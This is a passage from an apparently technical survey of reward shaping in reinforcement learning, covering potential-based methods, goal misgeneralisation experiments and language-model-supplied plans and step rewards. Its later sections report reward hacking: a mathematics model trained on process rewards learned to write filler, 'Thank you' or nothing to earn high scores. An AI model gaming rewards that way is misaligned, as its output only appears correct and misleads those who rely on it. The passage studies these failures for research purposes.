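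When the condition holds, the method reduces training shortfalls without changing the objective. But the agent has to keep a table of states and plan with a learned model. The analysis also assumes that the agent already knows the reward function and only has to learn what its actions do.

### Learning which shaping rewards to trust

Instead of choosing a schedule, the designer can let training choose the weights. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the agent the reward

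r + z(s, a)f(s, a),

where f is the shaping reward and z is a weight that can differ for every state and action. Training alternates between two problems. The policy learns to maximise the combined reward, and the weights then change in whichever direction makes the resulting policy earn more task reward. A negative weight turns a penalty into a bonus.

Calculating that direction is hard because the weights affect the task reward only through the policy. The researchers tried three approximations. The first gives the weights to the policy as an input, which adds little computation. The second traces how the latest policy update depended on the weights, and the third also traces earlier updates. The second and third need more computation, which grows with the size of the policy.

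They tested the method on a pole-balancing task with PPO and averaged the results over 20 runs. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell and zero otherwise, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. With discrete actions, PPO alone reached about 170 steps. Adding a shaping reward of 0.1 for pushing in the right direction raised this to almost 200. With continuous actions, the learned weights on this reward rose from 1 to as much as 1.8.

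The researchers then made the shaping harmful by subtracting 0.1 whenever the agent reduced the pole's tilt. Agents that used this reward at full strength performed poorly throughout training. With continuous actions, the approximation that needs the least computation reached about 130 steps and the other two about 180, close to PPO without shaping. The agents learned negative weights, which reversed the harmful rewards. New agents that started with these weights learned faster than PPO alone and performed better by the end. The method also beat the other shaping methods when the shaping rewards were random numbers between −1 and 1.

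A single learned weight worked better than a separate weight for each state and action when the shaping was all helpful or all harmful. Separate weights worked better when the shaping was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left. A plan that is wrong only in places is more like this mixed case.

A result from a different task suggests that adjusting the weights can undo a habit. Simulated hopping robots received extra reward for using little force, which conflicted with hopping well. Robots trained with the two approximations that need more computation first reduced their force and later increased it again. They earned far more task reward than robots trained with the alternatives.

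But the hopping robots received task reward throughout training, and the pole-balancing agent was penalised whenever it failed. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, an agent that has never reached the exit has received only zero reward. The estimated effect of every weight on the task reward is then also zero, so the weights don't change. The method can correct a changed objective only once the task reward starts to arrive, so it can't help a misguided agent reach its first success.

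### Moving away from earlier dead ends

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, attack the training shortfall directly. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, is for agents that receive a reward based on straight-line distance and get stuck where walls block the direct route. The agent makes two attempts from the same start to the same goal with the same policy. The place where one attempt ends becomes an "anti-goal" for the other. If an attempt ends in state s without reaching the goal g, its reward is

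min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, a)],

where d is distance and a is the anti-goal. An attempt that reaches the goal gets 1.

Suppose one attempt in the twelve-move maze ends 3 cells from the exit, in the dead end at the eastern end of the row just south of the wall. The table compares two places where the other attempt might end.

| End of the other attempt | Distance to exit | Distance to dead end | Reward from distance alone | Reward with Sibling Rivalry |
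|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell west of the dead end | 3.16 | 1.00 | −3.16 | −2.16 |
| In the western gap | 4.47 | 4.12 | −4.47 | −0.35 |

The ordinary distance reward is higher at the cell near the dead end, while Sibling Rivalry's reward is higher at the gap. Sibling Rivalry also leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of the policy update, unless that attempt reached the goal or the two attempts ended within a chosen distance of each other. Without this rule, the agent would keep learning from the attempt that ended in the dead end.

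The shaping fades without a schedule. When one attempt reaches the goal, the other attempt's anti-goal almost coincides with the goal, so its distances to the two nearly cancel. A failed attempt then gets a reward of about 0 and a successful one gets 1, as under the original sparse reward.

Trott and colleagues trained agents in a two-dimensional maze with many misleading dead ends. PPO with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs, and PPO with the ordinary distance reward never did. Hindsight Experience Replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the places they reached as goals, succeeded in one of five runs.

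The problem also arose without walls. In one task, the agent had to turn grid cells on or off to match a given pattern. Early on, random switching usually moved the grid further from the pattern, so agents trained with the ordinary distance reward learned not to switch anything. Sibling Rivalry prevented this. Agents trained with Hindsight Experience Replay also learned the task quickly, so paired attempts weren't necessary here.

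The method requires complete episodes and the ability to repeat the same start and goal, which is easier in a simulator than in a busy building. The update may also use only one attempt from each pair. In the hardest U-shaped mazes, success depended strongly on the distance threshold for keeping the closer attempt. The agent can break a habit if some of its attempts still end elsewhere, but if every pair ends in the same cell, the anti-goal provides no new direction.

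### Using the agent's own estimates as the potential

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, do without an outside plan. Their potential is

Φ(s) = ηV(s),

where V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the state's value and η is a number chosen by the designer. The potential changes as the agent learns. For learners with tables, they prove that training converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The final values are the original ones divided by 1 + η, and the best policy is unchanged.

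Using the agent's own value estimates as potentials removes the risk of a wrong plan, but also the information a plan could provide. If the task gives a reward only at the exit and all estimates start at zero, every potential stays at zero until the agent first reaches the exit. The method may speed up learning after that, but it can't guide the agent to its first success. An agent that overvalues a dead end also gives it a high potential, so the shaping offers no independent correction.

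For a simple learner that estimates only state values, the researchers show that the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number, so η = 2 triples the learning rate. Their deep learning experiments used a more complicated update, but part of the benefit there could still come from faster updates rather than better guidance.

The settings that worked best were also well outside the range covered by the proof, which limits η to about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. The best overall value in Atari games was about 2. Adamczyk and colleagues trained DQN agents on 40 games with six non-zero values of η and five runs of each. With the best non-zero value for each game, performance improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five of them, but it got worse in six others. The median score rose from about 45% to 60% of the human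 level. Choosing the best of six settings after seeing the results favours the shaped agents, so a designer who must pick η in advance should expect a smaller gain.

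## Will the trained agent pursue the goal when the plan no longer leads there?

If the plan led to the goal in every training maze, an agent that learned to go where the plan led would behave the same there as one that learned to go to the goal. A designer who fades out the shaping rewards and sees the agent reach the goal every time still can't tell which it learned.

### The moved door

Suppose the gap at the western end of the wall in the twelve-move maze is a door. Every training maze has its door there, so every planned route passes through it. The agent can see the whole map. After training, the designer closes the western door and opens one at the eastern end, so the agent can now reach the exit from S in four moves due north.

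The table gives the return from S, with γ = 0.95, for two policies that the agent could have learned.

| Policy | Western door (training) | Eastern door | Both doors open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortest open route to the exit | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Go to the western end of the wall, then to the exit | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |

In training, the two policies make the same moves and get the same rewards, with or without shaping, so more training in the same mazes does not favor the first.

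With both doors open, an agent that always heads west still reaches the exit. A designer would have to look at the route or the number of moves to notice the problem, because the success count would not reveal it.

Shaping can affect which policy the agent finds first, because it changes where the agent goes while learning. An agent that moves at random covers much of the southern room, while a shaped agent heads for the western door early on and sees less of everything else.

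Shaping could also counteract the habit if a few training mazes had an eastern door. If the planner computes new distances for each maze, the first step west from S in those mazes gives a shaping reward of −0.06. If the designer reuses the old distances, the same step gives 0.13, and the agent can learn only from the task reward that it is going the wrong way.

### Coins, corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the classic experiments on goal misgeneralisation, which didn't use plans. They trained PPO agents on video games whose levels varied between episodes. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

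Shah and colleagues repeated this experiment using a different learning algorithm, with the same result. They also made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's average reward, so the agent had apparently been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end.

The agent's value estimates would not have been enough to predict its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic and the policy had learned different proxies for the coin.

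Another game in the same paper is closer to a symbolic plan. The agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only the chests give a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. The agent had learned to treat an intermediate step as worth pursuing, although it was never rewarded for that step. A plan-based reward for picking up keys might strengthen this tendency, but the experiment doesn't show that.

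The agent's own success can also make an intermediate step obsolete. In a grid game designed by Shah and colleagues, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

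### The agent that followed its guide

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that other researchers had built to learn from a companion. It moves through a simulated three-dimensional world, 32 metres square and full of obstacles, and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, then disappeared at a random point. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order and continue alone.

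Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They used five spheres and 100 random seeds for each type of companion. The agent skillfully followed the anti-expert around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, whose total reward would usually be 0 or 1. The trained agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice that the anti-expert was wrong.

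It is tempting to treat the expert as a plan and conclude that plan-shaped agents will do the same. But the expert was something the agent could see, and it was still there during the test. A plan that acts only through the reward is gone by then, so the agent can repeat a habit but has nothing to follow. The agent also got no reward for staying near the expert. It followed because the order of the spheres was unpredictable and the expert was the easiest way to find it out. (Its training did include a side task of predicting the expert's position, which probably drew attention to the expert.)

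The experiment is more relevant to agents that receive a plan or a suggested next step as an input, like those of Jewett and Saisubramanian. These agents may follow bad advice if training never gives them a reason not to. The suggested remedy for the sphere agent was to train it with a wider range of companions, so that it learns when to follow them.

### Habits formed on a single route

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent can come to depend on its usual route even without a guide. Once an agent settles on one route, most of its new experience comes from that route. A neural network can then learn to ignore information that makes no difference on that route but matters elsewhere.

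In one test, called Diversion, the agent crosses a grid with two rows and seven columns and observes its row and column. The best route stays in the top row, so an agent that follows it can ignore the row number. The researchers then placed a diversion sign in the middle that forced the agent into the bottom row.

PPO agents at first improved both in the original grid and in the one with the diversion. As they committed to a single route, they got worse in the grid with the diversion but still did well in the original. DQN agents, which also learn from stored experience, kept performing well in both, provided their memory was large enough. In a related maze, DQN agents that stored 100,000 moves coped with a change of route, while those that stored only the latest 10,000 got worse because all their stored moves came from similar policies. The results are averages over ten runs.

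Random disturbances can help by pushing the agent off its route. In the same maze, replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline. But random actions weren't enough in a task where the agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other, because they rarely take the agent to the door without the key.

Suau (2025) used a version of this key task in *Breaking Habits* to look for a less demanding remedy. PPO and similar methods make an action more or less likely according to a score. The score can be the action's Q-value or its *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the states that the agent treats as the same. The table shows the scores for stepping towards the door when the agent is beside it and ignores whether it has the key.

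| Share of the agent's moves that are optimal | Chance of having the key there | Q-value with / without key | Advantage with / without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 1 / 0 | 0.305 / −0.695 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 / 0 | 0.006 / −0.994 |

Training on Q-values strongly encourages the agent to step forward whenever it has the key, but gives it no signal on the rare occasions when it doesn't. Training on advantages gives those rare failures much more influence than the routine successes. In three small grid tasks, agents trained on advantages did well even when Suau forced them off their usual route, while agents trained on Q-values did not.

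Most PPO software already uses advantages but rescales them within each batch of experience, which removes this effect. Agents trained with the rescaling failed the changed version of the key task. A designer can easily switch the rescaling off, but Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

None of these agents received shaping rewards. Shaping could plausibly make the problem worse, because with a good plan the agent finds one route sooner and spends more of its training repeating it. But shaping could also leave more time for practising in varied mazes, if the designer provides them.

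### Goals that outlast a change of reward

If early training instils the wrong goal, later training on the task reward alone may not remove it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained PPO agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in 8×8 mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal each. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents on a second goal for another three million steps, which produced 96 more agents. They put every agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

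The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of the pairings, and these scores predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairings. After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them.

If the two goals shared a feature, such as being a cross, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it. The second stage's new feature then gained much less value than it would have otherwise.

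This suggests a problem for designers who fade out a plan-based reward. Suppose the plan first teaches the agent to head for the western door, and the door is still in the west in later mazes without shaping. Training in those mazes could strengthen the habit instead of replacing it. This is only an analogy, since Brown and Young changed which object gave the reward and never used shaping.

Their results also show how hard it is to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Their agents generally favoured shape over colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

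*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) reports more direct evidence that the order of rewards matters. Agents that started with sparse rewards and later switched to dense ones generalised better than agents trained with only one type, or with the two in the opposite order. The tests included varied goal positions and new wall textures. The best time to switch was within the first third of training. Starting with sparse rewards reverses the usual practice of giving guidance first and then removing it, and it only works if the agent sometimes finds the goal without help.

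### How many mazes need a different door?

The obvious remedy is to move the door in some of the training mazes. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

Other tasks need more variety. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built grid versions of the earlier mazes and varied the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy differed from pursuing the goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, such levels had to make up about 10% of the total for agents to learn to pursue the goal in the corner maze and in the game with keys and chests. When the proxy was a dish that usually lay under the cheese, about 1% was enough.

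A small share may not be enough because a rare failure hardly lowers the average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose minimising the largest expected *regret*, the difference between the best return available in a maze and the return the agent gets. A policy that heads west has a regret of 0.86 in the worst maze, however rare that maze is. They prove that if a policy's largest expected regret is within 0.01 of the minimum, its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible in any mixture of the available mazes.

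The training methods keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and reuse them often. In the corner maze, all these methods worked when 1% of levels exposed the proxy, while ordinary training failed. The most advanced method also edits levels to create similar ones. When given the best possible return for each level, it worked in all three games at every non-zero share of proxy-exposing levels tested.

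The method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests when it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts. High returns were rare there, so the estimates were poor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the exact best returns by solving each level with a graph search, similar to the searches that compute shortest-path distances. A designer who already has a planner for shaping could therefore also use it to choose the training mazes.

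No method can concentrate training on mazes with eastern doors if the training mazes never include one and the edits can't create one. The designer has to think of moving the door, or at least use a maze generator that sometimes moves it.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the shaping instead of the training levels. It trains simulated robots in one standard environment and tunes the shaping rewards according to how well the robots do in separate environments, where two physical properties are between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. A designer could tune a plan-based reward in the same way, by testing the agent in mazes with doors in other places.

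### Has anyone tested a plan-shaped agent this way?

There seems to be no published experiment that trains agents with a plan that always uses one door, then moves the door and compares those agents with others trained without shaping. The comparison is essential because unshaped agents can also learn to keep going to the door's old location.

*Exploring Exploration* (2020) describes the closest design, a maze experiment for both children and artificial agents. In one condition, small rewards mark a path to the goal, and in the last phase that path is blocked. The researchers predicted that these rewards would make both children and agents slower to find the goal then. In early data, children given the small rewards did seem to explore less, but they did no worse in the last phase. Those data don't show what an artificial agent would do.

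There is direct evidence that agents trained with map-based rewards can cope with new surroundings, as did the drones that Zhang and colleagues trained on shortest-path distances and tested in new scenes. In *On Reward Shaping for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2020), a robot's reward depended on a map it built during training. The robot succeeded 84% of the time in one unfamiliar environment, compared with 61% for a robot trained with a standard reward. *SA-VLA* (2026) reports that dense rewards also helped when researchers fine-tuned robots and then tested them without adapting them to the task.

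These results are evidence against the idea that guidance generally harms generalisation. But none of the experiments trained the agent with a misleading regularity, such as a door that is always on the left, and then removed it. The claim that plan-based shaping makes this failure more likely is still inferred from agents that had no plan. A modest share of changed levels was often enough to correct those agents, so the variety of the training mazes probably matters more than the shaping.

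### Giving the agent a new plan

Another approach is to keep using the planner after training. In *Learning to Execute*, the policy receives a whole plan as input and learns to carry it out. If a door moves, the designer corrects the map, the planner produces a new route, and the agent can follow it without retraining.

The researchers chose final-volume-preserving shaping over potential-based shaping, partly because they wanted the agent's behaviour to depend on the plan. With potential-based shaping, a fully trained agent would pursue only the goal.

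The method reuses each episode to teach the agent many plans at once. It draws, say, 1,000 plans from memory, calculates the reward the episode would have earned under each, and keeps the ten with the highest totals. The agent then learns from the episode as if it had been following each of those ten plans.

The main task was to push a box to a target on a table. A crude planner produced plans in which the robot pushed the box in one direction, moved its tool to another side and pushed again. In a second version, the table had an obstacle in the middle and each plan went through a randomly chosen intermediate position. The researchers trained ten agents with each method and tested each agent 30 times with random starting positions and targets, so the plans were new to the agents but of the same kind as in training.

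They compared the method with four alternatives:

- copying the planned tool movements directly
- using a learned model to choose the action that should lead to the next planned state
- Hindsight Experience Replay, given only the final target
- Hindsight Experience Replay, given a series of nearer targets from the plan

Without the obstacle, copying the plan succeeded less than 20% of the time. The new method succeeded well over half the time after a million time steps and about 90% of the time after 30 million, and it outperformed all four alternatives. With the obstacle, the learned model did better at first, but the new method overtook it.

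The researchers also tested changing maps, in a small two-dimensional world where three obstacles changed size and position every episode. An agent given a planner's route around the obstacles succeeded about 90% of the time, while one trained with Hindsight Experience Replay never got above 60%. But the second agent was given only the goal, so it had no information about where the obstacles were. The layouts also changed throughout training, so this type of change was not new to either agent. The result shows that the agent can follow a new, correct plan, as a designer would need it to after moving a door.

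The agent could also improve on a clumsy plan. In the pushing tasks, it almost always pushed and turned the box in one continuous movement, skipping the planned step of moving the tool round the box. Reducing the plan from 50 states to 12 made no significant difference, and reducing it to three only slowed early learning. However, all of these plans still led to the goal.

*Learning to Execute* argues that a fully trained agent will reach the goal even if its plan is wrong, but also warns that a globally misleading plan can distract the agent. The researchers did not test a plan that goes through a blocked door. In their two-dimensional world, an agent that tries a blocked move stays where it is. If the agent's only inputs are its position and the plan, those inputs are the same after it hits the obstacle, so it may keep trying to go the same way. It would then resemble the agent that followed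 the anti-expert, since both learned from guidance that was reliable throughout training.

One safeguard is to let the agent reject a target. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and use a separate estimator to reject unreachable ones. If a plan went through a bricked-up door, the estimator would have to detect from the agent's observations that the door is closed, so it too would need training on routes that fail.

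## What changes when a language model supplies the plan?

The planners in earlier sections needed a map, a simulator or a hand-written list of actions, but a language model needs only a written description of the task. If a designer asks how to get through a locked door, the model can list steps such as finding the key. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can also compare two pictures and pick the one closer to the goal. This saves the designer a lot of work, but some of the answers will be wrong, and the designer has to turn them into a reward without knowing which ones are wrong.

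### From a description to a reward

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, describe a typical pipeline:

1. A language model reads the task and a short description of the current state, and lists up to 12 subgoals.
2. The model rates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal.
3. This score serves as the potential, so the agent gains reward when its score rises.
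4. A completion detector decides when the agent has finished the subgoal and moves it on to the next one.

They tested the first part on 20 small grid tasks with Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. On average, its plans covered 55% of the steps in the researchers' own plans. They were also more than twice as long, with 8.0 steps instead of about 3.6, and 5.3 of those steps matched nothing in the researchers' plans. Many were small movements, such as turning to face a wall. (The test compared words, so some of the unmatched steps may have been harmless.)

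The detector failed in a separate trial, where agents had to fetch a key and open a door. It relied on phrases such as "unlock the door" to identify subgoals, but the model worded its subgoals differently. In three training runs, no agent advanced to its second subgoal. Hounwanou and colleagues had switched off the shaping rewards to save computing time, so the trial doesn't show how well the potentials work.

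They also offer a proof that wrong scores can't change the best policy, but it doesn't account for changes of subgoal. The shaping reward for a move is γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g), where g is the subgoal at the start of the move. Suppose an agent finishes "find the key" with a score of 1, and its score for the next subgoal, "open the door", starts at 0. The agent's next move then subtracts 0 instead of 1, so the agent keeps the reward for finding the key. If a plan contains five invented steps, completing them can earn up to 5 before discounting. With a task reward of 1, the best policy may then take a detour to complete them.

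The designer can restore the guarantee by treating the subgoal as part of the state, so that the formula uses the new subgoal for s'. The potential must then also count finished subgoals, or it would drop from 1 to 0 each time the agent finished one.

Some designers have the language model write the reward function itself. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that such rewards do not guarantee policy invariance. This is true even if the agent can collect each bonus only once.

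### Learning a potential from pairs of images

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko use the exact potential-based formula and learn the potential from a vision-language model's comparisons. A simulated robot arm first explores for 10,000 steps without guidance. Then, every 4,000 steps, the method does the following:

1. It picks 20 pairs of images from the robot's experience and asks the vision-language model which image in each pair is closer to the goal.
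2. It trains a smaller network to give each image a score r, so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is exp(rᵢ)/[exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)].
3. It converts each score to a potential between 0 and 0.9, using 0.9/(1 + exp(−r)), and sets the potential of end states to zero.
4. It recalculates the shaping rewards in the robot's stored experience.

For example, images with scores of 1 and 0 have potentials of 0.66 and 0.45, and the network predicts that the vision-language model will choose the first image 73% of the time. The potentials stay below the task reward of 1, so the robot still gets a positive reward for reaching the goal.

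Müller and Kudenko trained robots with SAC on seven tasks, with five runs for each type of reward. They measured success by the task reward alone. To check the vision-language models, they collected 10,000 comparisons per task. Always choosing the same image would be correct 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct comparisons | Learning with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster than with a hand-designed reward |
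| Open a window | 54.7% | Much better than with the task reward alone |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than with the task reward alone |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better than with the task reward alone |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Better than with the task reward alone |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Better than with the task reward alone |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Better than with the task reward alone |

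Learning was slower and less reliable in the last three tasks, even though the comparisons were more accurate, because these tasks take place in a cluttered kitchen and are harder to explore. In the first four tasks, the vision-language model was strongly biased towards the second image, choosing it in at least 80% of comparisons. The method reduces the harm by ordering each pair at random, so the bias favours good and bad images equally often.

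RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, learns similar scores but adds them directly to the reward. It did about as well as the potential-based version on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks, while the potential-based version helped on all five.

Müller and Kudenko also tested deliberately wrong guidance on the door task. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that had the right answers but gave wrong ones at a chosen rate, with 20 runs at each rate. When at least 60% of the answers were right, robots learned faster. When every answer was wrong, the potential rewarded robots for moving away from the goal. These robots did worse at first than robots without shaping, but they still learned the task and eventually overtook them.

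The researchers suspect that even bad guidance made the robots explore more. However, the robots without shaping also stored five times as many past moves, which may have affected their learning. On this task, SAC sometimes finds the goal by chance. On tasks where it can't, a reversed potential could keep the agent from ever reaching it.

### Rewarding subgoals on websites

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) knowingly give up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Their agents are language models that carry out tasks on websites, such as finding the total on an invoice. The researchers argue that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in such complex environments because nobody knows the true potentials.

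In the MiRA training method, a larger model splits each task into subgoals, typically four. For the invoice task, these are to open the invoices page, search for the invoice, open it and read the total. At each step, a checker, also a language model, marks which subgoals the agent has completed. MiRA labels every step of a successful attempt with a progress value, which rises evenly between completed subgoals. Suppose a successful attempt with three subgoals completes the first two at steps 2 and 4 and ends at step 9. Progress is 1/3 at step 2, 1/2 at step 3 and 2/3 at step 4, then climbs steadily to 1 at step 9.

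A network P learns to predict this progress from the agent's actions and the current page. The agent's reward for each step is the task reward plus

0.3 × [P(s') − P(s)].

This formula leaves out the discount factor, which is 0.9 here, and doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. A failed attempt can therefore end with a shaping reward of up to 0.3. As with the progress rewards in *Tev*, training can then favour an agent that succeeds less often but gets further when it fails.

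Wang, Gooding and colleagues train the agent's policy on returns that include the progress rewards, so their shaping isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unbiased. They argue that it does because a separate critic learns only from the task reward, but that critic doesn't remove the progress rewards from the returns the policy learns from.

The researchers tested agents based on Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, on 165 web tasks. An agent trained only to imitate demonstrations completed 30.9% of them. Further training with two earlier reinforcement learning methods raised this to 33.3% (DigiRL) and 35.1% (WebRL), while training with MiRA raised it to 43.0%. Without the progress rewards, MiRA reached only about 35%, roughly eight percentage points lower. Replacing MiRA's policy update with a more common one reduced success to about 33%.

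They also varied the weight on the progress rewards, using a separate set of validation tasks:

| Weight on progress | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

At 0.5 and above, agents did worse than agents without progress rewards. The researchers believe these agents pursued progress on subgoals at the expense of finishing the task. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened because the objective changed or because training fell short.

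The subgoals were a useful but imperfect guide. Attempts that completed all of them succeeded 79% of the time, but 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one. Wang, Gooding and colleagues didn't train agents with deliberately wrong subgoals.

A language model also supplied the task reward during training. This judge often accepted an attempt that ended on the right page without checking the agent's answer. After training with MiRA, agents got stuck in about 21% of attempts, down from about 33% after imitation alone. However, they finished with a wrong result in about 31% of attempts, more than before. The researchers attribute part of this increase to the judge and part to agents learning to finish while still uncertain. The final success rates don't include progress rewards.

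### A distance map with a penalty for danger

*AtlasVA* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a potential with a penalty that changes the best policy by design. The agent is a vision-language model with three billion parameters, and its guidance comes from the simulator. An *affinity map* uses distances from breadth-first search to give higher values to places closer to the goal. A *danger map* marks places where the agent is likely to get stuck, such as corners in Sokoban.

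For a move from position p to position p', the added reward is

w₁ × [affinity(p') − affinity(p)] − w₂ × danger(p').

The first part is a change in potential, without the discount factor. The second is a penalty for entering a dangerous place, and the agent never gets it back. Both weights are 0.05 in Sokoban and 0.3 in the robot tasks. With a weight of 0.3, an agent loses 1.5 by crossing five cells of maximum danger. It gets 1 for success and at most 0.3 from the affinity map, so without other bonuses it would do better to give up than to cross those cells.

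The maps also change during training, as the method gradually replaces the initial values with statistics from the agent's own attempts. This can create new errors. The danger map records where failed attempts ended, so if the agent often runs out of time just short of the goal, that area looks dangerous. The affinity map records which places successful attempts visited. If every success in the twelve-move maze follows the same route, every cell on that route has the same affinity, and the agent no longer gains anything for moving along it towards the exit.

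Wang, Hu and colleagues still report high success rates. Their agent solved 79% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 61% for VAGEN, an earlier training method, and 14% for the same model without training. It also succeeded every time in five types of robot task. Removing the added rewards lowered success in every environment, but the researchers removed both parts at once, so it isn't clear whether the danger penalty helped.

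The experiments measured success by completed tasks and didn't test deliberately wrong maps. The agent also saw the maps as coloured images during testing, and the method computed new ones for new Sokoban layouts, so the results don't show what the agent learned to do without guidance.

### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Language models that learn to solve mathematics problems often get a sparse reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To give more frequent feedback, researchers train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. The score can measure how likely the step is to be correct, or how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer.

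Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of solving a problem. It then writes the four steps below, and the process reward model does not detect the mistake in the third.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Change in chance | Score for looking correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.5 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Restates it in other words | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes a subtle arithmetic mistake | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1 |
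| Gives a wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 | 1 |

The changes add up to −0.3. They would add up to 0.7 for any solution that ended in the right answer, because the intermediate chances cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Restating the equation ten more times would add nothing to this total, but it would add 10 to the total if steps were rewarded for looking correct.

The chance of success is harder to measure, though. The designer can have the model finish the solution many times from each step and count the correct answers. With 20 attempts and a true chance of 50%, the typical error is about 11 percentage points, enough to hide the effect of many useful steps. Asking another model for the estimate takes less compute. TIPS, which Wang, Gooding and colleagues mention, rewards increases in a teacher model's estimate of the chance of success. If that estimate rises from 30% to 90% on a persuasive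 wrong answer, the rewards add up to +0.6. The designer can prevent this by replacing the final estimate with the actual result.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines a step's reward as the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. It warns that if the process reward model favours plausible steps over valid ones, the language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. The formula also favours short solutions, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If each step has an estimated 90% chance of being correct, the total reward is −0.11 for one step and −1.05 for ten.

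### How models exploit step rewards

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that each added shaping reward gives the model something new to exploit. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with a process reward model, which had learned from human judgements of individual steps. When the researchers rewarded the language model with the sum of the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The process reward model gave high scores to introductory thinking, so the language model learned to write such passages without solving the problem.

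They then replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps. If three steps score 0.8, 0.7 and −0.6, the sum is 0.9, which encourages the model to repeat the first step. The lowest score is −0.6, which discourages the whole sequence, and the model can't raise it by adding more high-scoring steps.

With this change, step rewards alone brought the average score to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding only correct final answers, and in about 30% as many updates. These scores are from the best saved version of each model. At update 270, the model trained on step rewards alone began to get much less reward for correct answers, while its step rewards rose. The researchers were tracking the reward for correct answers but not using it in training. The model had learned to write "Thank you", or nothing. The process reward model scored these responses highly because its scores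 didn't account for the fact that nothing followed them.

Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3%. This safeguard also has limits. In another run, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues doubled the step rewards. Training collapsed within five updates, soon after the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct.

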